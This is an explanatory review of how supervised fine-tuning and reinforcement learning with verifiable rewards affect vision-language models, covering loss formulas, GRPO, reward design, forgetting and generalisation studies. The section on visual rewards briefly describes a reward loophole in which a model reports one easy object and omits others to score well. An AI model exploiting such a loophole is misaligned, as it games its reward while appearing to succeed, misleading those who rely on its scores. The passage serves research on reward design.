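# Shallow learning and forgetting in the supervised fine-tuning of vision-language models

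## What do the two training methods do to a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers first train it on a very large set of captions, documents and web pages, then adapt it to particular uses in a shorter stage called post-training. The two main post-training methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). SFT raises the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in fixed example answers. In RLVR, the model writes its own answers, an automatic check scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

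Critics of SFT say it can teach the look of a good answer without the skill behind it, and can damage abilities the model already had. Many of them propose RLVR instead. Commercial developers mostly use both. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models with SFT, then imitation of stronger models, then reinforcement learning. To compare the methods, researchers train separate copies of the same starting model, usually one that already follows instructions.

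### From image to tokens

A VLM has three parts. The vision encoder turns an image $I$ into $v = f_{\text{vis}}(I)$, a list of $S_v$ feature vectors of width $d_v$. The projector converts each vector to width $d$, which the language model works with, giving $x_{\text{vis}} = g_\psi(v)$. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the words of the question as input and generates the answer. This notation comes from *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025).

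Much of this research starts from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba. Its encoder resizes each image so that the sides are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The projector joins each group of four neighbouring patches and passes them through a small two-layer network, which returns one vector, or visual token. An image of 448 by 448 pixels thus yields 1,024 patches and 256 visual tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each visual token has 3,584 numbers, the same as a word's vector, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that it enters the language model's context in the same way.

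Newer models keep this design with some changes. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The later Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, images and video from the start, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds on it, still describes a vision encoder that produces the visual tokens. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), by the Keye Team at the video company Kuaishou, treats encoder, projector and language model as the standard arrangement.

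A vision-language model outputs only text, so SFT and RLVR both act on the same quantity, $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, which is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to an answer $a$ when the prompt $x$ contains an image and a question. The training signal passes back from the written answer through the projector into the encoder, so training on text can change how the model processes images unless the developers freeze those parts. The Keye Team froze the encoder and projector while training on video with reinforcement learning, whereas Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, updated every parameter under both methods.

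### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT needs a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$ with reference answers $a^*$. People may write the answers, or a stronger model may. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, for example, sampled worked solutions from Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and used rejection sampling to select about 50,000 of them. For a reference answer of $m$ tokens the loss is the following sum, and training minimises its average over the dataset:

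$$\ell_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log \pi_\theta\!\left(a^*_t \mid x, a^*_{<t}\right).$$

The term for each position is larger when the model gives the reference token a lower probability. A reference token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

The condition $a^*_{<t}$ in the formula stands for teacher forcing. When the model predicts the fifth token, it receives the first four tokens of the reference answer, even if it would have generated different ones. This makes training efficient, because a single pass through the network gives the loss at every position. However, the model is trained only to continue reference answers, while in use it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes.

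The loss also gives every token the same weight. In a worked solution of two hundred tokens that ends in a one-token answer, the answer contributes only one of the two hundred terms, and much of the sum comes from set phrases, layout and connecting words. A model can reduce its loss substantially by learning to predict these before it gets the answer right.

Perplexity restates the same quantity per token. For an answer $a$ it is

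$$\text{PPL}(a \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\right).$$

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been chosen from four equally likely ones. Low perplexity means that the model could easily have generated the text itself, but the text may still be wrong, since a model may also assign high probability to its own habitual errors.

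### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR needs something to check answers against, such as the correct number or the true position of an object, but it doesn't need reference solutions. The model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to a question, and a program assigns each rollout a reward $r$. Training aims to raise the expected reward. Researchers call the rollouts on-policy data because the model being trained writes them.

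The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematics in text-only models. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how good an answer the model should expect to give. GRPO saves that expense by comparing rollouts with one another. For each question it samples a group of $G$ rollouts, 64 in the DeepSeek experiments, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

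$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage marks a rollout as better than its group, and every token in it then becomes more likely. A negative advantage makes every token in the rollout less likely. The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

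Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability at the time of sampling. The clip limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. At the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.01 when sampled, raising its probability above 0.012 doesn't increase the objective further. This example comes from *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek scored its rollouts with a trained reward model. RLVR keeps the algorithm but replaces that model with a rule.

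The last term is an optional penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually the starting model. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. Suppose the starting model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence from the trained model to the starting model, $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{start})$, is 0.64, while $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{start}\,\|\,\text{trained})$ is 1.61. If the trained model never gave the second answer, the first divergence would rise only to 0.69, but the second would become infinite. GRPO's penalty has the trained model on the left, so it is heaviest on text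 that the trained model now writes but the reference model would hardly ever have written. It is light on answers that the trained model has stopped giving. Zhu and colleagues tested an add-on to SFT that penalises the divergence from the old model to the new one, which is large when the new model loses answers the old one gave.

Many recent recipes omit the penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Youtu-VL* (2026), the report on a small open VLM, also omits it and attributes faster and more stable training to this and other choices.

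### Rewards for visual tasks

Questions with one short answer are scored by exact match. Lai and colleagues give a score of 1 if the answer equals the reference, ignoring capitals and extra spaces, and 0 otherwise. This works well for counting questions, although *Youtu-VL* gives partial credit for large counts, based on the relative error. A lucky guess can also match the reference, so *Youtu-VL* excludes true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from its training data.

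To locate an object, the model writes the coordinates of a box. The check compares this box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two equal squares overlap by half their width, the IoU is one third. In *Youtu-VL*, a box earns full marks if its IoU is at least 0.5 and proportional marks below that.

With several objects the details of the formula start to matter. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-RFT++*, add three terms for object detection:

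$$R = R_{\text{IoU}} + R_{\text{conf}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The first is the mean IoU of the predicted boxes, with poor matches set to zero. The second rewards high stated confidence in boxes that match and low confidence in boxes that don't. The mean covers only predicted boxes, so a model that reports one easy object and leaves out five others can still score well. In one of its tasks, finding the differences between two images, the Keye Team prevents this by dividing by the number of predicted or true boxes, whichever is larger. It also deducts points for duplicates.

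Format checks test whether a program can parse the answer, such as whether the reasoning is between the required tags and the final answer is in its box. Both Lai et al. and Yu et al. weight accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1. The Qwen3-VL developers instead specify the format in the prompt and give no separate reward for it. None of these rules tests the reasoning itself. For open-ended questions that rules can't grade, developers use another model as a judge, so the reward is only as reliable as that model.

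### One question under both methods

Take a photograph of seven cyclists and the question of how many there are. The model produces four rollouts, which end in 7, 6, 8 and 6. An exact-match check gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.433, so the correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. (This uses the standard deviation with division by $G$, as in *MIRL* (2026), a paper on RLVR for VLMs. Software that divides by $G-1$ gives +1.5 and −0.5.) Other outcomes lead to other updates:

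| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | all zero |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | all zero |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.075 | 0.043 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

If all four rollouts are wrong, or all four are right, none is better than the others, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *DAPO* therefore discards such groups and samples more questions until the batch is full. The Qwen3-VL developers removed image questions that a strong model got wrong in all sixteen attempts, and those that the model in training already answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

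The last row of the table applies the 0.9 and 0.1 weighting to four wrong answers, one of which also breaks the format. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the small difference in reward into advantages as large as those in the first row, so RLVR can make a full-sized update based on format alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the division's general bias towards questions on which the rewards vary little. For example, a correct rollout in a group of sixteen has an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only correct one, but +1 if eight are correct.

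SFT on the same photograph raises the probability of the reference answer, 7, regardless of what the model would have said. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is 1.39. If it was 0.001, the loss is 6.9 and the gradient is larger, since the gradient on the correct token's score is one minus its probability. At a probability of 0.001, a group of four rollouts would include a correct answer only about once in 250 attempts, so GRPO would almost always have no correct answer to reinforce. Yu and colleagues give this as the reason SFT did better than RLVR on their weaker models.

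*DeepSeekMath* describes both methods with one formula. Each update sums the gradients of the log-probabilities of a text's tokens, each multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in GRPO the model generates the text and the coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative. SFT can therefore introduce wording and steps that the model would never have produced, and it trains the model to copy the reference whether or not the model already had a good answer. RLVR can only shift probability among outputs the model already produces.

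### Two separate complaints

Superficial alignment is a change in style, format or apparent reasoning without a matching change in underlying skill. For example, a model may learn to write "let me count each cyclist in turn" and still miscount. Researchers can look for superficial alignment by measuring accuracy on the new task, preferably with an out-of-distribution test, which keeps the task but changes the rules, wording or images.

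Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on a new one.

Superficial alignment and forgetting can each occur without the other. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven datasets in turn. SFT raised its accuracy on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, from 21.8% to 62.2%, well above the 41.3% that GRPO reached. Part of that gain may be familiarity with the dataset's style of answer, but style alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 40 points on unseen questions. Over the same sequence, the model's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 90.5% to 76.1%, so it forgot while also learning something substantial. In the reverse case, superficial alignment without forgetting, a model would pick up a manner of reasoning but improve at nothing and keep all its old abilities.

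A VLM can evidently learn a new task well through SFT without heavy forgetting. Zhu and colleagues trained the VLM LLaVA-OneVision on five skills in sequence, including counting and reading clocks. Updating the whole model improved each new skill by 29.9 points on average but lowered scores on general benchmarks by 27.4 points. Updating only the projection matrices of the attention layers, which govern how the language model combines information from different tokens, improved the new skills by 24.9 points and lowered the general scores by 0.6.

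### How researchers measure forgetting

One measure of forgetting is the drop in score on held-out benchmarks, which test general ability and are not used in training. Zhu and colleagues average eight of them, covering charts, diagrams, documents and everyday scenes. Their starting model scored 76.4, and a loss of 27.4 points left it at 49.0.

The other measure follows a sequence of tasks and compares each task's best accuracy with its final accuracy. With $P_{k,i}$ as the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $k$, Lai and colleagues define

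$$\text{FM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(P_{T,i} - \max_{k\in\{i,\dots,T\}}P_{k,i}\right).$$

If accuracy on a task is 70% after its own training, rises to 72% during the next stage and ends at 60%, the task contributes −12. Zhu and colleagues instead subtract the accuracy measured immediately after the task's own training, which gives −10 here. Unlike the version with the maximum, theirs can be positive when later training helps an earlier task. The last task always contributes zero under the formula above, so the −10.4 that Lai and colleagues report for SFT over seven tasks corresponds to an average of about −12 over the six tasks the model could have forgotten. Forgetting was much smaller with RLVR.

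Both measures of forgetting make a method look better if it learns little. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the projector, the model lost 1.3 points on the held-out benchmarks but gained only 2.3 on the new skills. In the sequence measure, a task whose accuracy never rose far also has less accuracy to lose. A fair comparison of SFT with RLVR therefore needs both the amount forgotten and the amount learned, measured in the same run.

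## Does supervised fine-tuning teach the task or only the form of the answer?

The debate over what SFT teaches began with text-only language models, when researchers found that a small amount of fine-tuning could turn a pre-trained model into a usable assistant. This apparently worked because the model had already learned most of what it needed during pre-training.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

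*LIMA* (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, while alignment (post-training that makes it follow instructions and behave acceptably) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for alignment, so *LIMA* collected only 1,000 prompts with responses. The prompts were diverse, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. Human judges found the resulting model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, according to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on answering questions from the scientific literature.

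If the model already has the knowledge, SFT may only need to select a style. This becomes a problem when the example answers come from a more capable model, because the student model can copy the style of an answer without being able to work it out.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% after, while a second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. Yet on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score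 fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model extract knowledge it already has, which is close to the LIMA position. They also expected VLMs trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models to fail in similar ways.

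### Measuring how much of alignment is style

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence by comparing aligned models with their base models, meaning the same models after pre-training only. The aligned model first writes an answer $o$ to a query $q$, choosing its most probable token each time. At every position, the base model then receives the query and the aligned model's answer so far, and ranks all possible next tokens:

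$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid q, o_{<t}).$$

A position is unshifted if $\eta_t = 1$, marginal if $\eta_t$ is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is higher. Across 1,000 queries to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. Shifted positions were similarly rare in two model pairs whose aligned model had gone through SFT only. Shifted positions often held words that organise an answer or begin a refusal, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The differences between the base and aligned models also shrank as the answer went on.

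Lin and colleagues then prompted the base models, without further training, with three examples in an assistant's style, a method they call URIAL. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat the versions that developers had aligned by training. The scores covered qualities such as clarity, engagement and safety as well as factual accuracy, so they depended heavily on presentation.

The share of shifted tokens measures how often alignment changes the next word, but not how much the change matters. A digit that can determine whether a calculation is right counts the same as an opening "Hello". Continuing text that the aligned model has written also helps the base model at each step, since it might never have started the answer that way on its own.

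Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured the effect on accuracy instead. A language model's internal layers turn the text so far into a vector $h_t$, and a final matrix $W$ converts that vector into a score for every possible next token. They froze the base model's internal layers and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to the final matrix, so that the token scores became

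$$\hat{l}_t = (W_b + \Delta W)\,h_t.$$

Training minimised the KL divergence from the aligned model's token distribution to that of the corrected base model. Whatever the correction can reproduce is superficial knowledge by their definition, because the model still processes the text exactly as before and only selects its words differently. The results for Llama 2 were:

| Test | Size | Base model | New final matrix only | Fully aligned |
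|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful requests, harmful answers | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The correction reproduced all of the improvement in safety and, across the two model sizes, 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. These figures cover alignment as a whole, not just supervised fine-tuning, because Llama 2's chat models were also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

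One of the maths problems shows what the correction misses. The task is to find the total price of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model just added 68, 80 and 55. With the correction, it set out the steps and got all three products right (204, 160 and 330), but gave their sum as 894. The aligned model gave the correct total, 694. Even given the aligned model's working, the base model would have written 8 as the first digit, so a single shifted token made the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

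The example also shows that form and skill are hard to separate completely. The step-by-step layout is a matter of style, but it led the model to do multiplications it had skipped before. Some of the 58% is therefore a real improvement in what the model can do.

### Does skill keep growing with more examples?

If SFT only selects a style, its benefits should level off quickly. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Performance $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law:

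$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 4, for instance, doubling the score would take sixteen times as many examples, so the score would rise slowly but not plateau.

They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall with further training. This breakdown is better evidence than the total score because it separates what the model learns quickly during SFT from what it learns slowly.

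In a second comparison, Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on 1,000 LIMA examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 examples from GSM8K's own training set. Although the LIMA model was much worse at maths, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its answers 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24% of the time. Familiarity with GSM8K's type of problem may explain some of the 46.5%, but the model still had to solve new problems.

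Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that a rising curve doesn't refute the hypothesis, which never specified what level of performance should come easily. They define the complexity of a task, for a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least $\delta$:

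$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so any known program gives only an upper limit. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that short programs are enough for many tasks that would be complex without the model.

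The programs were very short. The base model Olmo 3 32B scored below 30% on GSM8K without adaptation and 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. It reached 78.4% with a program the size of a single photograph, and much longer programs added little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the last part of the improvement may need far more information, which would fit the slow gains Raghavendra and colleagues observed.

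They also object to using the final matrix as the boundary of superficial knowledge. Training only that matrix gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to count knowledge as already present only if a linear layer can read it out.

Post-training still matters on this account. After pre-training alone, the smaller Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Part of this may be familiarity, since the post-training data included GSM8K's training set. An ability that takes hundreds of kilobytes of adaptation to reach is of little use to someone typing a question, so making it available is a gain, whether or not we call it new. *YUBI-STAG* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes the hypothesis as contested in its strong form.

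### Pseudo reasoning in vision-language models

In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) made the complaint about VLMs. They wanted to give these models the long, self-checking reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Because DeepSeek-R1 reads only text, they had to describe each image to it in words.

The researchers took questions from nine existing image datasets and had an OpenAI model write a detailed caption for most of the images. DeepSeek-R1 received the caption and the question, with instructions to answer as if it were looking at the image. Another model then removed phrases such as "the caption says", and a third compared the final answer with the known one so that only examples with correct answers were kept. The researchers took expressions such as "wait" or "double-check", which they call aha moments, as a sign of difficulty, and meant the examples containing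 them for reinforcement learning. This left 126,413 examples for SFT and 25,195 for reinforcement learning.

A typical training example answers a question about a scatter plot with the phrase "From what I can see" and reports that the red dots trend downward, but its author never saw the dots. The student model receives the image, but the SFT loss gives equal weight to predicting phrases about looking and predicting facts that depend on looking. The check on the final answer doesn't establish whether the steps before it are sound.

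Chen, Tu and colleagues trained four Qwen models on this material and tested them on six benchmarks of visual maths and logic. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 31.8 before training, 21.6 after SFT on 25,000 examples, and 12.7 after SFT on all 126,000. Training it on a separate set of 55,000 examples with aha moments gave 21.3. Across the four models, the average relative drop in score was 32% with 25,000 examples and 47% with 126,000. The scores of the 7-billion-parameter models fell about as much as those of the smaller ones.

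The paper attributes the losses to "pseudo reasoning paths", which resemble the reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning but are long, hesitant, uninformative and often wrong. They can include pseudo aha moments, in which the model writes "wait" but makes no useful check. The paper's sample answers illustrate this explanation and the benchmark scores are consistent with it, but neither shows that pseudo reasoning caused the whole decline.

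GRPO without SFT did better. Scores rose from 31.8 to 35.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 40.1 to 42.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.8 to 32.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, but slipped from 20.5 to 20.3 for Qwen2-VL-2B, the smallest model. The gains were small compared with the losses from SFT. The method was not purely RLVR, because its rewards combined automatic checks on numbers, multiple-choice answers, formulas and boxes with a trained reward model for open-ended questions.

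Prior SFT also made GRPO less effective. Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 19.8 after SFT on 25,000 examples followed by GRPO, well below its starting score. A version without instruction tuning scored 30.7 with GRPO alone and 25.7 with SFT first. Even 5,000 SFT examples lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score after GRPO.

After SFT on 10,000 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B began GRPO with an average reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the untouched model. The SFT model ended at about 0.35, while the untouched model reached about 0.5. Any answer that the program couldn't parse earned zero, so at least part of the SFT model's head start was probably knowledge of the required format, which the untouched model learned during GRPO anyway. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* reports a similar mismatch in text models, where high scores after SFT don't reliably predict the gains from later reinforcement learning.

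Some details of the set-up may have exaggerated the damage. The tests stopped every answer at 800 tokens, so a model that had learned to reason at length could be cut off before it reached its conclusion. On two of the benchmarks, DynaMath and WeMath, the Qwen2.5-VL models lost as much as 98% of their score after the heavier SFT. Unfinished answers would explain a drop that large more easily than weaker reasoning would. The researchers also chose the 25,000 examples for their high perplexity, so the smaller set consisted of the text that Qwen models predicted least well.

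Chen, Tu and colleagues take a more moderate view in the journal version. They write that SFT can help models that initially struggle to follow reasoning instructions, and conclude that only a minimal amount of SFT data is necessary.

### Opposite results from the same models

Yu and colleagues trained the same four Qwen models and got the opposite result from SFT. The scores below are averages for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The two studies used different sets of benchmarks and scoring methods, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

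| Source of the SFT reasoning | Start | After SFT | After GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, working from captions | 31.8 | 21.6 or 12.7 | 35.4 |
| Larger Qwen2.5-VL models | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 |

SFT raised the average for all four models in this second study by 2.7 to 8.6 points. It also improved the results of later GRPO training, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B reaching 51.2 after both stages. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest of the four, SFT added only one point to the later GRPO result and made no real difference when the later training used *DAPO*'s variant of GRPO.

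The amount of SFT can't explain the contrast. Yu and colleagues went through about 50,000 examples three times, which is slightly more training than one pass through 126,000. The source of the reasoning is a more likely explanation, but the sources differed in two ways. The Qwen teachers could see the images, and their writing resembled the student's. Yu and colleagues emphasise the similarity in writing. In a further test, SFT on reasoning from another source lowered scores on general visual benchmarks more than SFT on Qwen-style reasoning did. That test measured the loss of old abilities, so it doesn't settle why the maths scores moved in opposite directions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having one teacher solve the same problems from the images and then from captions.

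*ReGround* (2026) takes up the concern about foreign reasoning. It cites Chen, Tu and colleagues for the view that a teacher's traces encourage imitation, and its method limits all reasoning text to what the student would write. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) points instead to the weight of long reasoning in the SFT loss. Giving the short answer more weight during SFT raised accuracy by up to 3% after SFT and up to 5% after GRPO. The imbalance therefore seems to matter, but these gains are too small to offset losses like those in the first row of the table.

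### Telling form from skill

Safety training is another case in which VLMs can learn form. *Safety Mirage* (2025) finds that accidental correlations in the fine-tuning data can make a model base its refusals on surface wording, which leaves it less safe than it appears.

Out-of-distribution tests give better evidence of skill than tests that resemble the training data. One out-of-distribution test for a VLM keeps the question but changes the image. A model that has learned to count cyclists should change its answer when the number of cyclists in the photograph changes, and should decline to answer when the photograph is blank.

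VLMs often fail this kind of test. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) paired questions with blank images or with genuine images of the wrong subject. The models still gave plausible answers in 45% to 88% of cases, depending on the model and training run. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this problem because they pair every question with the right image. Further training cut the rate to between 3% and 18%, but it also made the models refuse to answer some questions about valid images. It eliminated the failures on blank images, and the remaining failures involved wrong images from the same domain. A blank image is much easier to recognize than one that doesn't support the answer, so the models may have improved partly by learning surface cues.

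To apply the test to SFT, researchers would need to run it on the same model before and after training. If accuracy rose but the answers depended on the image no more than before, the model would have learned mostly the form of the answer. Counting format errors and reasoning errors separately, as Raghavendra and colleagues did for text, would also help separate learning the form from learning the task.

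Correct answers don't guarantee sound reasoning under reinforcement learning either. In *From Illusion to Intention* (2025), a model rewarded only for its final answers scored 87.6% while its intermediate steps of visual reasoning disappeared. This may be acceptable if only the answers matter, but anyone who intends to rely on the written reasoning needs to test whether the answer depends on it, for example by altering a step and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

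Evidence from inside the model could also help. *RL Makes MLLMs See Better than SFT* reports a clear advantage for reinforcement learning on strongly visual questions and examines how each method changes the vision encoder. The SFT runs by Chen, Tu and colleagues can't show how SFT changes the encoder because they kept it frozen, so the features it extracted from each image stayed the same.

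## Does supervised fine-tuning memorise where reinforcement learning generalises?

The best-known out-of-distribution comparison of the two methods is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became the debate's slogan. The researchers trained a VLM on a task under one rule and tested it under another. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, an initial round of SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RLVR (using PPO rather than GRPO). Both continuations had the same compute budget, which for RLVR included generating rollouts.

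### Two tasks with a change of rule

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model must write a formula that equals 24, using the value of each of four playing cards once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt always includes the rule that applies.

Suppose a model must make 24 from an ace, a three, a six and a king. The training rule counts the king as 10, so 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 is a correct answer. The test rule counts the king as 13, so the model needs a different formula, such as 3 × (13 − 6 + 1). A model that ignores the stated rule will give the first formula and fail.

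The other task, V-IRL, uses real street views. The model follows written directions past named landmarks and chooses an action at each point along the route. In training, it gives each turn as a compass direction, such as "northeast". In the test, it must use "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right" instead, so the correct answer depends on which way it is facing. Both tasks also have a text-only version, which describes the cards or surroundings.

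The scores below are for the new rules. The card scores are the share of hands solved, and the navigation scores are the share of individual actions that were correct.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

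The damage from SFT is clearest in navigation. A model that chose the right action four times in five before SFT was almost always wrong afterwards, although the test differed from the training task only in the words for turning.

RLVR's gains are smaller than the slogan suggests. In the card game, the RLVR-trained model still failed on about 85% of hands. In visual navigation, models trained with either method completed no more than 1% of whole routes under the new rule. If steps were independent, a model with 45% accuracy per step would finish a ten-step route about once in 3,000 attempts.

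RLVR's gain under the new rule also depends on retries. The card game allows up to five attempts at a hand, with a message from the checker after each failure, and one success is enough. RLVR trained the model in this setting, while the SFT examples showed only one correct answer. When Chu and colleagues allowed one attempt in the text version, RLVR added 0.48 points under the new rule, compared with 5.99 points when they allowed ten. They also tried SFT on examples that included failed attempts and the checker's messages, and the model still did worse under the new rule. They took this as evidence that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than from its data, but the extra examples varied the attempts and not the rule.

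### New colours, new cities and reading the cards

Two further tests kept the rules and changed the images. After training on spades and clubs, the model played with hearts and diamonds. RLVR raised its score from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, the model navigated 18 routes in nine cities around the world. RLVR raised its score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. These percentages correspond to 3, 14 and 2 of the 18 routes. The test is small, but a difference of eleven routes is unlikely to be chance, and it is much better evidence for "RL generalizes" than the earlier three-point gain in the card game.

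Chu and colleagues also measured how accurately the model read the four cards. Its accuracy improved with RLVR and fell with SFT. They suggest that SFT concentrated on the reasoning tokens, which outnumber the tokens that name the cards. But the RLVR reward deducted 1.5 points whenever the model misread the cards, so it directly encouraged accurate reading. Rewarding correct formulas alone might not have produced the same improvement.

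SFT also struggled to learn the visual card game under its own training rule. Chu and colleagues tried various learning rates and froze different parts of the model, but no run scored above about 30%. SFT's low score on the new rule in this version therefore reflects poor learning as well as any memorisation.

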